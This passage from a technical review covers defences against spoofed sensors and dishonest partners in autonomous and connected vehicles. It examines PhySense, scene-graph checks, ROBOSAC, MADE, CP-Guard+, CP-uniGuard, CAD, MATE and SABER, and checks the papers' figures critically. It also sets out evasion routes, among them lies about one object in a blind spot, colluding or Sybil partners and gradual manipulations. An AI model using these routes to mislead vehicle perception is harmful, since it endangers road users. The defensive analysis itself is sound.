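Size mattered most, but PhySense estimates it from the camera images, so it isn't independent of the camera. When the 3D boxes came from a LiDAR detector instead, accuracy fell to 85.6%. The LiDAR detector missed some objects even though nobody had manipulated its data.

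Yu and colleagues also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, in tests that included printed patches, screens and projectors. PhySense did almost as well in these tests as on the datasets, though its performance dropped slightly when passing objects blocked the view. The screens and projectors often failed in daylight, so the researchers tested those attacks only in the dark, such as in garages or on roads in the evening.

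The researchers tried three adaptive strategies against PhySense. When they targeted texture and motion analysis, 12% of the manipulations got past PhySense on at least one object. When they used its final label as feedback, 7% did. Trying to exploit the labels carried over from earlier frames never worked. These results are encouraging, but the attack on texture and motion left out size, the evidence whose removal did the most harm. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker with more computing time could do better.

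PhySense averaged 0.037 seconds per input on a powerful desktop processor and graphics card. Its designers acknowledge that false sensor readings could corrupt the physical features it relies on. PhySense corrects the labels of detected objects, so it would not reveal an object the recognition software missed.

### Comparing a scene graph from each sensor

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, propose comparing the relations between objects in different sensors' data. The method is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines neural networks with explicit rules or symbols. Each sensor's data produce a scene graph, in which objects are nodes and relations such as "in front of", "next to" and "following" are links.

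The proposal has two checks. The first tests each graph separately against physical and everyday knowledge, so it could reject an impossible arrangement even with only one sensor. The second matches the objects in the camera and LiDAR graphs, then compares the relations between those objects. A relation that appears in only one graph could indicate noise or manipulation.

The target is the kind of manipulation in the frustum study, where a false LiDAR position stays in line with the camera's view of the real object. Hallyburton and Pajic calculate that an attacker who can also resize an object's 3D box within plausible limits could move it more than 40 metres while its projection still overlapped the camera's rectangle by over 90%. A box of fixed size could not move nearly that far.

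The main example is a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck. A large AI model builds a scene graph from the camera image, while geometric rules build one from the LiDAR detections. The researchers then move the van farther away in the LiDAR results. Its box still lines up with the camera's detection, but the van's relation to the truck now differs between the two graphs.

The evidence consists of case studies. The paper illustrates three scenes, one from the Carla simulator and two from nuScenes, and gives no detection or false-positive rates. The researchers altered the positions of detected objects rather than attacking a physical sensor. They proposed the check against physical knowledge but did not test it.

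Hallyburton and Pajic say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first method demonstrated to detect such attacks from a single vehicle. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 tests of track-to-track fusion, which also used one vehicle's sensors and almost eliminated the false dangers from objects moved along the line of sight. Scene graphs may still prove useful, but nobody has shown that they work better than track-to-track fusion.

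The value of spatial relations between objects would depend on what else is in the scene. If a van is 25 metres away and a truck is 60 metres away, a manipulation could make the van appear 50 metres away without changing their order. Relations such as "near" and "far" might reveal the change, but only if the camera model estimates them accurately. On an empty road, there would be no other objects to compare the van with.

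Ordinary errors could also cause false alarms. The researchers warn that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions, and that the large AI models they used are slow and can give unpredictable answers. They plan to train smaller models for this task.

Comparing the camera and LiDAR graphs can show which object is in dispute more easily than which sensor is wrong. If every conflicting relation involves the van and all the others match, the van's position is probably wrong in one of the graphs. To tell which one, the vehicle still needs a third source, such as a radar or another vehicle with a view of the van.

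## Connected vehicles compared by agreement: ROBOSAC and its successors

Another vehicle can see the scene from a different place, and its sensors are unaffected by faults in the ego vehicle's wiring, but it may send false data. ROBOSAC and several later methods decide which partners to trust by testing whether their data fit what the ego vehicle has already perceived. These tests work well when false data disrupt the whole scene, but are much weaker when the false data concern a place that only the partner can see.

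### What the vehicles share

A vehicle that receives a partner's raw point cloud can test it for physical contradictions, such as missing shadows, but point clouds take a lot of bandwidth. Lists of detected objects are short and easy to compare, but they leave out whatever the sender's software missed. As a compromise, vehicles in most collaborative perception research share intermediate features.

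As in feature-level fusion inside one vehicle, the first part of a neural network turns each vehicle's LiDAR data into a feature map, a grid with a list of numbers for each cell. The ego vehicle shifts and rotates the maps it receives to fit its own position, merges them with its own map, and runs the rest of the network to detect objects.

Feature maps are hard to inspect because no single number in them means "car" or "empty road". In one set of experiments in *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), each map had 32 × 32 cells with 256 numbers per cell, or about 262,000 numbers. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can't interpret the maps by eye, so moderate changes go unnoticed.

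The vehicles also generally run the same network. A dishonest partner therefore has a full copy of the ego vehicle's software and can calculate which small changes will do the most damage. *Among Us* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which the ego vehicle had an average precision of 63.5 alone and 81.3 with five honest partners. When one of the five was malicious and there was no defence, average precision fell to 39.7, lower than when the vehicle worked alone.

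### ROBOSAC looks for a group that agrees

Fang and colleagues designed ROBOSAC to find honest partners without knowing how the malicious ones alter their data. They adapted it from random sample consensus, a standard way of fitting a model to data that contain outliers. For each frame, ROBOSAC works as follows:

1. The ego vehicle detects objects using only its own data.
2. It picks a random subset of partners, merges their features with its own and detects objects again.
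3. It pairs up the boxes from the two results and calculates how much they differ.
4. If the difference is below a threshold, it uses the merged result. Otherwise it draws another subset.

If no subset passes within a set number of draws, the vehicle relies on its own perception for that frame.

The method assumes that honest partners change the result a little and malicious ones change it a lot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler manipulation could go undetected, although they knew of none at the time.

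### How many draws it takes

If two of five partners are malicious and the ego vehicle picks two at random, the first is honest with probability 3/5. If it is, the second is honest with probability 2/4, so both are honest with probability 3/10. The chance that N independent draws all fail to find an honest pair is 0.7 to the power N. That is 1.4% after 12 draws and just under 1% after 13, so the vehicle needs 13 draws for a 99% chance of finding an honest pair.

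Independent draws can repeat a pair that has already failed. Seven of the ten possible pairs contain a malicious partner, so a vehicle that never repeats a pair will reach a clean one by the eighth draw.

ROBOSAC calculates the number of draws with a simpler formula, where p is the desired confidence, η the share of malicious partners and s the size of the subset:

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)^s), rounded up

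In this example it gives 11 draws instead of 13, because it treats the second partner as honest with probability 3/5 instead of 2/4. The gap is larger for bigger subsets:

| Honest partners wanted | Chance that a draw is clean | Draws by ROBOSAC's formula | Draws needed for 99% | Most draws without repetition | Average measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/10 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3/10 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 3.1 |
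| 3 | 1/10 | 19 | 44 | 10 | 10.4 |

The formula's error shows up in the experiments. For three partners, ROBOSAC reached agreement within 19 draws in 86% of frames, not the 99% given by the formula. The exact probability is 1 − 0.9^19, or 86.5%.

Testing the five partners one at a time would take only five tests and would identify all three honest ones. Fang and colleagues reject this approach because it doesn't scale. Sampling takes fewer tests when there are many partners and the vehicle needs only a few of them. With 20 partners, four of them malicious, seven draws are enough to find three honest ones with 99% confidence.

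### ROBOSAC's results

Fang and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset of several vehicles sharing LiDAR data. With one malicious partner out of five and up to seven draws per frame, average precision was 77.3, compared with 78.0 for three partners known to be honest. A single draw per frame gave 69.8, which is still better than using no shared data. These results come from one scene of 100 frames.

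Each draw took 27 milliseconds, on top of 17 milliseconds for the ego vehicle's own detection. V2X-Sim has five frames a second, so there is time for about seven draws per frame, and thirteen would take nearly two frames.

If the same vehicles travel together, the ego vehicle can keep using the first subset that passes. This raised the speed from 14 to 37 frames a second, but the ego vehicle would not recheck a partner that later began to send false data.

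The formula needs the share of malicious partners, which a vehicle on the road wouldn't know. ROBOSAC can estimate it by first testing all five partners together, then subsets of four, three and so on. With two malicious partners, this took about 20 draws spread over two or three frames and succeeded in nine of ten runs. This method assumes the share stays the same, although traffic changes constantly.

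### MADE applies two tests to each partner

Zhao and colleagues test partners one at a time. Their method, short for Malicious Agent Detection, calculates two scores for each.

The match loss compares the ego vehicle's own detections with its detections after adding the partner's features. It rises if an object's detected position shifts or its confidence score falls. The reconstruction loss is based on the change in the feature map instead. A neural network is trained to compress and rebuild the changes that honest partners cause, so it should rebuild unfamiliar changes poorly.

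MADE turns each score into a p-value by comparing it with stored scores from honest partners:

p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high) / (1 + number of honest scores)

If 19 of 999 honest scores are at least as high, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Running two tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so MADE applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction. It flags a partner if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05.

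Zhao and colleagues tested this on V2X-Sim with three strengths of alteration:

| Test | Malicious partners flagged (weak / medium / strong) | Honest partners flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Match loss only | 67% / 96% / 97% | 12% to 15% |
| Reconstruction loss only | 26% / 73% / 83% | 2% to 3% |
| Both | 59% / 96% / 95% | 6% to 8% |

All three versions had a target false-positive rate of 5%. The version that used only the match loss missed that target by a wide margin, possibly because the stored scores came from scenes with two or three vehicles while the test scenes had four. This kind of p-value is reliable only if the stored cases resemble the new ones.

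False alarms also reduce average precision on DAIR-V2X, a dataset of real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside unit. The vehicle's average precision was 59.4 alone and 65.0 with the roadside unit. When MADE was running and the roadside unit was honest, it was 60.6, so false alarms removed about four-fifths of the benefit of collaboration. Using the match loss alone preserved nearly all of the benefit (64.9), which suggests that the reconstruction test was the cause.

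Zhao and colleagues also considered malicious partners that work together. MADE tests partners separately, so each can make a change too small to detect while their combined effect is large. With two malicious partners out of three, average precision was 53.8, compared with 57.4 if MADE had removed both. With all three malicious, it was 44.0, below the 49.6 the ego vehicle achieved alone. The attackers optimized their joint effect on detection but not their scores on MADE's two tests, so a fully adaptive attacker could do better.

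### CP-Guard+ tests the features directly

ROBOSAC and MADE have to run object detection again for each test. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by subtracting each partner's feature map from the ego vehicle's and training a classifier to recognize the differences that malicious partners produce. On the same hardware, CP-Guard+ processed a median of 70 frames a second, compared with 57 for MADE and 21 for ROBOSAC.

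The classifier needs labelled examples of honest and malicious partners. Hu and colleagues created 42,200 of them from V2X-Sim by altering features in five ways. At the weakest strength tested, CP-Guard+ flagged 82% of malicious partners on average and about 0.1% of honest ones. At that strength, it flagged at least 99% of alterations calculated in many small steps, but only 57% of those calculated in a single step and 56% of those consisting of random noise. At the next-weakest strength, it flagged 97% of malicious partners on average.

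Hu and colleagues then left one kind of alteration at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on the omitted kind. At the weakest strength, average detection fell to 74%, and detection of the single-step kind fell from 57% to 29%. The results for the next strength are unreliable because the paper's individual figures are identical to those from the full training data and don't match the average printed below them.

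All these examples came from one simulated dataset. Hu and colleagues say they did not test attackers who optimize their data to evade the classifier.

### CP-uniGuard splits the partners into groups

CP-uniGuard, by largely the same team, needs neither examples of malicious data nor the number of malicious partners. It splits the partners into two random groups, merges each group's features with the ego vehicle's, and compares each result with what the ego vehicle detects alone. If the two agree, it accepts the group. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the check, until it has isolated every malicious partner or found as many honest ones as it needs.

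If B and D are malicious among partners A to E, CP-uniGuard might first test {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and both groups fail. It then tests {A, B}, C, D and E, and only {A, B} and D fail. Finally it tests A and B, for a total of eight tests. If D and E had been the malicious pair, the first group would have passed and the search would have taken four tests. The average over all random splits is 6.6 tests, the same number Hu and colleagues measured.

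That is more than the five tests needed to check the partners one by one. Splitting saves tests when there are many partners and few are malicious. For example, isolating one malicious partner among 64 takes 12 tests.

The paper says this method consistently needs fewer tests than ROBOSAC, but its results don't support that. With four of five partners malicious, the method needed eight tests, while ROBOSAC needed an average of 4.7. Where the method did need fewer, the paper compared it with ROBOSAC's hardest setting, finding every honest partner at once. With two malicious partners, ROBOSAC needed about ten draws to find all three honest partners but only three to find two of them.

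CP-uniGuard also adjusts its threshold as it runs. It stores the recent agreement scores of accepted and rejected groups, and sets the threshold midway between a high score from the accepted groups and a low score from the rejected groups. Because it sorts these scores by its own decisions, the scores from a manipulation it misses are counted as normal and can affect later thresholds.

Hu and colleagues' proof that this threshold keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 5%, is invalid because they mistake the score that 95% of honest groups fall below for the score that only 5% fall below. In their experiments, the threshold settled at about 0.4 from a range of starting values.

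On V2X-Sim, CP-uniGuard's average precision was 80.2 to 80.4 with malicious partners present, compared with 64.1 for the ego vehicle alone. CP-uniGuard's paper compares this with 74.5 to 77.9 for ROBOSAC, but those figures match the ones in ROBOSAC's own paper, where the vehicle used only three partners and the alterations were larger. On DAIR-V2X, CP-uniGuard scored 58.3. Its paper gives 59.4 as the upper limit "where no attack is present", but MADE's paper reports the same score for the vehicle without its only partner. The DAIR-V2X result therefore shows that CP-uniGuard removed a malicious roadside unit, but doesn't show that it preserved the benefit of an honest one.

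### When the ego vehicle may be wrong too

The four methods so far check partners against the ego vehicle's own perception. If someone spoofs the ego vehicle's LiDAR, honest partners disagree with it, and it may reject them all. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the PhySense team) therefore checks every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, against the accepted result from the previous frame.

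The Jaccard similarity measures how well two frames match. It is the number of objects found in both frames divided by the number found in either. If each frame has ten objects and nine match, the similarity is 9 / (10 + 10 − 9), or 0.82. Yu and colleagues found that it averaged about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 when any vehicle sent malicious features.

When the similarity drops, the method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference, splits the vehicles into two groups and tests each group against the previous frame. It normally needs only these two tests per frame, however many vehicles there are. It spreads the search over several frames and counts how often each vehicle has been in a group that passed.

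In a random split, each malicious vehicle has a one-half chance of being in a given group, so the probability that the group contains none of the k malicious vehicles is (1/2)^k. If a quarter of the results are clean, the method estimates two malicious vehicles, since (1/2)² is 1/4.

The method is "pseudo-random" because it chooses later splits by how suspicious each vehicle is. It estimates the number of malicious vehicles, rounds that down, puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in the first group and puts the rest in the second. If the estimate is too low, a malicious vehicle remains in the second group, both groups fail and the estimate rises. Once all the malicious vehicles are in the first group, the second group passes and the estimate falls slightly. The estimate therefore settles around the true number.

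With five vehicles in V2X-Sim, including the ego vehicle, the method averaged 2.5 tests per frame and settled within two to five frames. It identified every malicious vehicle, but when two of the five were malicious it wrongly excluded 6% of the honest ones. The method needed about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20, or about 20 seconds and up to 100 seconds at five frames a second. Until it settles, it uses only vehicles that have passed at least one test.

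When two of the five vehicles were malicious, the method recovered 79% to 87% of the average precision lost to the attack, depending on how the attacker calculated the manipulation. The paper's abstract instead describes these figures as shares of the original precision.

The method assumes that the first frame is correct instead of trusting the ego vehicle, and every later reference depends on that frame. It also misses small changes. If all ten objects from the previous frame remain and one fake car appears, the similarity is 10/11, or 0.91, which is higher than in ordinary driving. An attacker could add or remove objects one at a time, much as gradual false detections misled the tracker in the frustum study.

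### The places the ego vehicle can't see

A partner vehicle is most useful where something blocks the ego vehicle's view, but there the ego vehicle can't use its own perception to check what the partner reports.

If the ego vehicle detects 12 cars and a partner's data reveal three more behind a lorry, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of detections is 12/15, or 0.8. If the partner instead hides one of those three cars and invents another nearby, the similarity is still 0.8. A stricter threshold would not separate the two cases, and it would reject the most helpful partners, because an honest partner that revealed 12 hidden cars would score only 0.5.

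The match loss avoids penalizing helpful partners because it considers only objects the ego vehicle had already detected. New objects therefore do not increase the loss, even if they are invented, such as a fake car behind a lorry. CP-uniGuard's agreement score for object detection has the same form. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that partners who coordinate false objects in the ego vehicle's blind spot may evade it.

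Tests on the features, such as CP-Guard+ and MADE's reconstruction loss, have a better chance, since they might detect an unnatural pattern even where the ego vehicle sees nothing. But if someone spoofs an honest partner's LiDAR, the partner's network will process the false points normally and produce features that look like those of a real car.

The high detection rates come from attacks meant to cause as many errors as possible across the whole scene, which were the main attacks in all five papers. These attacks disrupted objects that both vehicles could see, so the vehicles' disagreement about those objects exposed the manipulation. An attacker with a narrower aim, such as hiding one pedestrian at a junction, has no reason to disturb anything else.

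More partners can help if they see the same hidden place. Identifying one false report takes at least three sources that can be compared, according to the rule for diagnosing faults, and three vehicles with a clear view behind the same lorry may be rare. Partners can also collude. Hu and colleagues suggest following objects over several frames to see whether they move plausibly. Hidden objects often come into view later, so the ego vehicle can check old claims and judge their senders by the results. Trust scores and maps of free space build on these ideas, but confirmation two seconds later may come too late for the decision that depended on the claim.

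The ego vehicle can limit the harm by acting on unconfirmed reports only when they would make it more cautious. It could slow down for a pedestrian that only one partner reports, but refuse to drive faster past a lorry because a partner reports that the road behind it is empty. A false pedestrian would then delay the vehicle, and if a partner hid a real one, the vehicle would be no worse off than if it had no partners. To do this, it has to keep its own detections separate from the merged result, so that a partner can't erase an object it sees for itself. However, honest partners could then no longer help it pass blind spots faster, which is one of the reasons for sharing data.

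## Connected vehicles judged by free space and past conduct

ROBOSAC and its successors mostly check whether a partner's data fit the ego vehicle's perception as a whole, so they can miss a false claim about one object. Two other approaches test claims about particular places. One compares maps of occupied and free space, and the other tracks how reliable each partner's claims have been over time.

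### Maps of free and occupied space

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, proposed a check called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). Each vehicle turns its LiDAR data into a flat map of the road and broadcasts it:

1. It discards the points that lie off the road or on the road surface.
2. It groups the remaining points into objects and marks the area inside each object's outline as occupied.
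3. It divides its surroundings into narrow sectors, like slices of a pie. In each sector, it marks the road up to the nearest object as free.
4. It marks everything else as unknown, including the space behind objects and anything more than about 50 metres away.
5. It attaches an estimate of each object's motion, so that the receiver can correct for small differences in timing.

A map takes up only about 10 kilobytes and, unlike a feature map, makes claims that a program can check directly.

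The receiving vehicle then looks for areas that one map marks as free and another as occupied. Next it merges the maps, leaving out disputed areas unless its own LiDAR covers them, and compares the merged map with the objects it detected from the shared data. A car detected in free space may be fabricated, and an occupied area with no detected object may contain a real car that someone has hidden.

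CAD ignores conflicts smaller than a set area. If the fused data contain a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide where an honest vehicle detects empty road, the conflict covers 9 square metres. If a timing error moves a real car forward by half a metre, the conflict covers only 1 square metre. A threshold of 3 square metres would separate the two cases, but CAD would then also ignore an invented pedestrian.

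A dishonest partner can defeat the comparison between maps by sending a false map that doesn't conflict with the others. But a fabricated car can do harm only if it appears among the detected objects, where it still conflicts with an honest vehicle's free space.

### How well the maps exposed false data

Zhang and colleagues tested CAD on simulated traffic with three to five connected vehicles, one of them sharing false data. They used 300 scenarios with an invented car and 300 with a hidden one, and placed each of these cars within 30 metres of the victim.

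| Manipulation | Data shared | Attacks detected | All wrong detections flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car invented | Point clouds | 84% | 81% | 2.0% |
| Car hidden | Point clouds | 81% | 38% | 5.6% |
| Car invented | Feature maps | 83% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Car hidden | Feature maps | 84% | 43% | 2.2% |
| Car invented | Object lists | 81% | 85% | 2.7% |

The "all wrong detections" column includes ordinary perception errors. Its low figures for hidden cars come mainly from real cars that the software missed beyond the range of the maps. The paper's abstract reports that CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3%, better than any row of these results. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds from the same test results, so new scenes might produce more errors.

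Using only its own map, the ego vehicle flagged 70% to 78% of all wrong detections in the tests with invented cars and 24% to 29% in those with hidden cars. Adding the other vehicles' maps raised these figures by only 7 to 14 percentage points.

Timing mattered more. When the researchers randomly delayed half of the LiDAR frames by 0.1 seconds, CAD flagged about 60% of wrong detections in the tests with invented cars, at a false-positive rate below 5%. Without the motion correction, it flagged only 35%. Pedestrians were harder because they occupy little ground. CAD flagged 78% of wrong detections in the tests with invented pedestrians, but its false-positive rate rose to about 14%.

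The study also tested LIFE, which Hallyburton and colleagues had judged only from its design. LIFE's comparison of camera and LiDAR objects flagged about 80% of errors when a partner sent false point clouds, but its false-positive rate was 26%.

For the real-vehicle tests, Zhang and colleagues recorded eight scenarios with three connected cars at Mcity, a mock city for vehicle testing. They added false data to the recordings afterwards, so the tests did not include a live attack on a moving car. In one scenario, a false car approached from the blind spot of the victim vehicle, which was turning right. Another vehicle's sensors showed that the space was empty, and CAD detected the false car when it was 15 metres from the victim. In another scenario, the false data hid a car approaching from behind as the victim pulled out. The victim's own LiDAR still recorded a solid object there, and CAD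 raised a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential collision.

In the other scenarios, the warning came at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. With 1.5 seconds' notice, a car that brakes immediately at 6 metres per second squared can avoid hitting a stationary obstacle at speeds up to 18 metres per second, or about 65 km/h. That is enough on most city streets but not on a motorway.

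### What occlusion leaves untested

CAD works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the disputed place. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. The uncovered 4.4% is about 120 square metres, enough room for a dozen cars, and tends to lie behind other objects. Coverage would be lower with fewer connected vehicles.

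When only one source covers an area, a system can do little except accept or ignore its data. *Distributed Multi-sensor Multi-view Fusion based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (2019) describes a simple case with two fixed sensors, in which the fusion centre has to rely completely on each sensor in the area that only that sensor covers.

Some false claims also go undetected when visibility is good. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) reports that small shifts in a real object's position can stay below the conflict thresholds, and that existing defences flagged fewer than 13% of these shifts.

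### Trust in vehicles and trust in objects

A record of many conflicts might show who is lying, even though a single conflict doesn't. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (not to be confused with MADE), which keeps such a record for vehicles and roadside sensors. Each participant sends a central computer its position, its list of tracked objects and its field of view. The participant calculates its field of view from its LiDAR data, by finding how far the laser pulses reach in each direction before something blocks them.

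The field of view determines what the computer can learn from a report or an omission:

| Object's location | Participant reports it | Participant doesn't report it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the field of view | Supports the object's existence | Counts against the object's existence |
| Outside the field of view | No match expected | No evidence either way |

Without this distinction, a vehicle parked behind a lorry would lose trust for failing to report a pedestrian on the other side.

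MATE keeps a trust estimate for every participant and every object. Each estimate is a Beta distribution over values from 0 to 1, with parameters α and β that act roughly as counts of favourable and unfavourable evidence. The mean trust is α / (α + β). Setting both parameters to 1 gives a uniform prior, under which every level of trust is equally likely before any evidence arrives.

Suppose vehicle A reports a car in a place that B and C can also see, but B and C report nothing there. A and B each have a mean trust of 0.9, and C has 0.8. MATE weights each piece of evidence by the trust in its source, so from a uniform prior the reported car gets

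α = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9

β = 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7

mean trust = 1.9 / (1.9 + 2.7) = 0.41

MATE then updates its trust in the vehicles from this result. A reported an object whose trust is 0.41, so A's evidence for this frame is 0.41. B and C did not report it, so their evidence is 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. If the dispute continues, trust in A falls faster than trust in B, A's later reports count for less, and trust in the disputed car falls further.

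MATE makes its trust estimate more cautious in two ways. It can give strongly negative evidence extra weight, so that a participant gains trust slowly and loses it quickly. It also gives evidence less weight as it ages, because an attacker may compromise an honest vehicle at any time. The fusion software gives distrusted participants less influence on the estimated positions of objects, and flags or removes distrusted objects.

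Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at simulated city intersections with four participants. When one participant reported stationary objects that didn't exist, MATE removed 94% of the error this added to the combined picture. When two participants reported moving objects that didn't exist, MATE identified both participants and removed 76% of the added error on average. When one participant hid two real objects, the combined picture hardly changed because the others still reported them, but the trust assigned to that participant fell quickly. These results come from individual cases and assume that the central computer has not been compromised. The researchers left the problem of participants misreporting their fields of view for later work.

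### One lie among a hundred truths

An average over all of a partner's claims can hide a serious lie. With a uniform prior, 100 truthful reports give α = 101 and β = 1, so the mean trust is 101/102, or 0.99. After one lie, β is 2 and the mean is 101/103, or 0.98. That drop of 0.01 is too small to serve as a warning, even if the lie hid a car that was about to hit the ego vehicle.

Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem if the partner keeps reporting everything else accurately. Suppose it reports on 20 objects in every frame and misreports the same one each time. After ten frames it has made 190 true reports and 10 false ones, so its mean trust is 191/202, or about 0.95. The mean stays close to 0.95 however long the false reports continue.

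Giving lies more weight helps, but it also penalizes honest mistakes. If each false report counts nine times, the mean in this example tends towards 19/(19 + 9), or 0.68. An honest partner that makes random errors in 5% of its reports would get the same score, so the average can't be used to tell scattered mistakes from a persistent lie about one object.

### A separate record for each object

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, proposed a selective Bayesian estimator, SABER, to make that distinction. It keeps MATE's overall trust estimate and adds a separate one for any combination of partner and object that looks suspicious:

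1. A cumulative-sum test, similar in purpose to SAVIOR's, looks for a partner that repeatedly omits an object it should see or reports one that nobody else supports. To limit false alarms, SABER considers only objects fairly close to at least one participant.
2. When the test's score crosses a threshold, SABER opens a separate Beta estimate for that partner's reports about that object. It also counts the contradictions that led up to this point.
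3. It judges those reports against the other participants' evidence only. A partner can't support its own false claim, directly or through its earlier reports.
4. It gives a contradiction more weight when the other evidence is clear. If the others give the object a trust of q, the weight is proportional to |2q − 1|, which is 0 when q is 0.5 and 1 when q is 0 or 1.
5. The partner's final trust is the lowest of its overall trust and its trust on any object under investigation.

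In the 20-object example, a separate record for the disputed object contains only the ten lies. With a uniform prior, its mean is 1/12, or about 0.08, while the pooled estimate is still 0.95. True reports about the other 19 objects can't raise the disputed object's score. SABER's real calculation starts from the partner's overall trust and weights the evidence, but it follows the same principle.

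Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases from OPV2V, a simulated dataset with three to five connected vehicles per scene. In each case, one partner behaved honestly for ten frames and then lied for ten, or for about a second at ten frames per second. These are the results when it lied about one object:

| Manipulation and data shared | Estimator | Dishonest partner flagged | Honest partners flagged | AUROC |
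|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object hidden, object lists | MATE | 97% | 15% | 0.94 |
| | SABER | 90% | 3% | 0.98 |
| Object invented, object lists | MATE | 11% | 10% | 0.53 |
| | SABER | 100% | 6% | 0.96 |
| Object hidden, feature maps | MATE | 95% | 26% | 0.87 |
| | SABER | 86% | 1% | 0.96 |
| Object invented, feature maps | MATE | 34% | 21% | 0.63 |
| | SABER | 88% | 1% | 0.97 |

The feature-map rows use the manipulations from the CAD study. MATE flagged more of the partners that hid objects, but it also flagged about 4 to 20 times as many honest ones. When a partner invented an object in a shared list, MATE did little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the partner's own reports, which raise MATE's trust in the false object. Their test of SABER without its third step supports that explanation. When SABER counted the suspect's own reports and kept the same alarm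 threshold, it caught only 6% of the partners that hid objects and none that invented them.

ROBOSAC rejected only 2% to 4% of the dishonest partners in the feature-map tests, about the same share as of honest ones. This confirms that a test of agreement across the whole scene can miss false data about one object. LUCIA, which compares whole feature maps, did no better than guessing in these tests. However, LUCIA flagged 91% of dishonest partners and SABER flagged 86% when a different manipulation altered the whole map to hide an object.

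SABER needs several frames to build up evidence. When a partner added a fake object to its list for only five frames, SABER caught it in 1% of cases, compared with 27% after seven frames and 100% after ten. The AUROC was already 0.95 after five frames, so most dishonest partners had lower trust than honest ones but had not yet fallen below the fixed alarm threshold. A higher threshold would catch them sooner but also flag more honest partners. A partner that kept switching between objects could also avoid detection by spreading the evidence across them.

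The test cases favoured detection because at least two honest participants could see the location of every invented object throughout the attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SABER may be unable to tell which of two equally trusted partners is right when they contradict each other. They also exclude a partner that falsely says it can't see an object, which withholds help without making a claim that anyone can test.

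### What a signature proves

Vehicles can attach a digital signature to every message. The sender calculates the signature from the message and a private key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes the message on the way. A certificate from a trusted authority shows that the public key belongs to an authorized participant.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but not that its content is true. Zhang and colleagues point out that standards for vehicle messages, such as IEEE 1609.2, can't stop false data because a dishonest vehicle changes the data before signing it.

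Trust estimation still depends on signatures. Without them, an outsider could impersonate an honest vehicle, either to ruin its record with false claims or to use its good record to make those claims more believable. A signature also gives an investigator evidence of who made a claim, although the key may have been stolen.

Privacy protections make it harder to judge vehicles by their past conduct. Connected-vehicle systems commonly let cars change their certificates from time to time so that strangers can't follow them. If a trust estimator can't link the old certificate to the new one, a vehicle loses its record, good or bad, with each change.

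### False identities and dishonest majorities

A vehicle that holds several valid identities can send reports that appear to come from several vehicles. The extra reports add no evidence because they all come from the same source, but an estimator that treats them as independent will count each one.

Suppose one honest partner with a trust of 0.9 sees an empty stretch of road, and three new identities report a car there. If each new identity starts with a trust of 0.5, the false car gets α = 2.5 and β = 1.9 under MATE's basic formula, so its mean trust is 0.57. The honest partner then starts to lose trust for not reporting the car.

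Hallyburton and Pajic suggest starting new participants with a very uncertain trust estimate to limit their early influence. But in MATE's formula, a report's weight depends on the mean of that estimate, so the mean has to start low as well. If each identity starts with a mean of 0.1, three identities give the false car a trust of only 0.41, but ten raise it to 0.51. Low starting trust also delays the influence of honest newcomers. The authority that issues certificates can help more by preventing one vehicle from using several at once.

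Free-space maps could also be used to check the positions that vehicles claim, though none of these studies tried this. If a vehicle claims to be where an honest vehicle sees empty road, either the claimed position or the identity is false. The test would miss a false identity whose claimed position is out of sight or matches that of a real car that isn't connected.

Several dishonest vehicles can cause the same problem without any false identities. MATE identified two dishonest participants out of four, but Hallyburton and Pajic warn that a false object is harder to expose when several participants report it. A roadside sensor with high starting trust could outweigh them, though the system would then depend on that sensor being honest. SABER's tests included only one dishonest partner at a time. If most participants sent the same false report, SABER's reference would be wrong, and its lowest-score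 rule could flag an honest partner for disagreeing with them about a single object.

CAD has an advantage here because it doesn't need a majority to detect a conflict. One honest vehicle that detects free space can contradict any number of partners that report a car there. Deciding which report is right is harder, and Zhang and colleagues note that majority voting has limited value when honest vehicles are not in the majority. Voting can also fail when most vehicles are honest, because a dishonest partner can send false data to one victim and accurate data to everyone else. CAD therefore lets the ego vehicle's own map override the others, unless another check has found that its sensors are compromised. A dishonest majority can't make the ego vehicle accept a car where its own LiDAR shows empty road, but can still mislead it about places that no honest vehicle can observe.

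## Reconstructing an accident from video, LiDAR, motion data and logs: Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove about 6 metres with her trapped underneath. There is no sign that anyone tampered with its sensors. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, although some of the car's camera and motion data suggested that a person was underneath. Afterwards, Cruise and its regulators disagreed about how much of the evidence the company had shown them.

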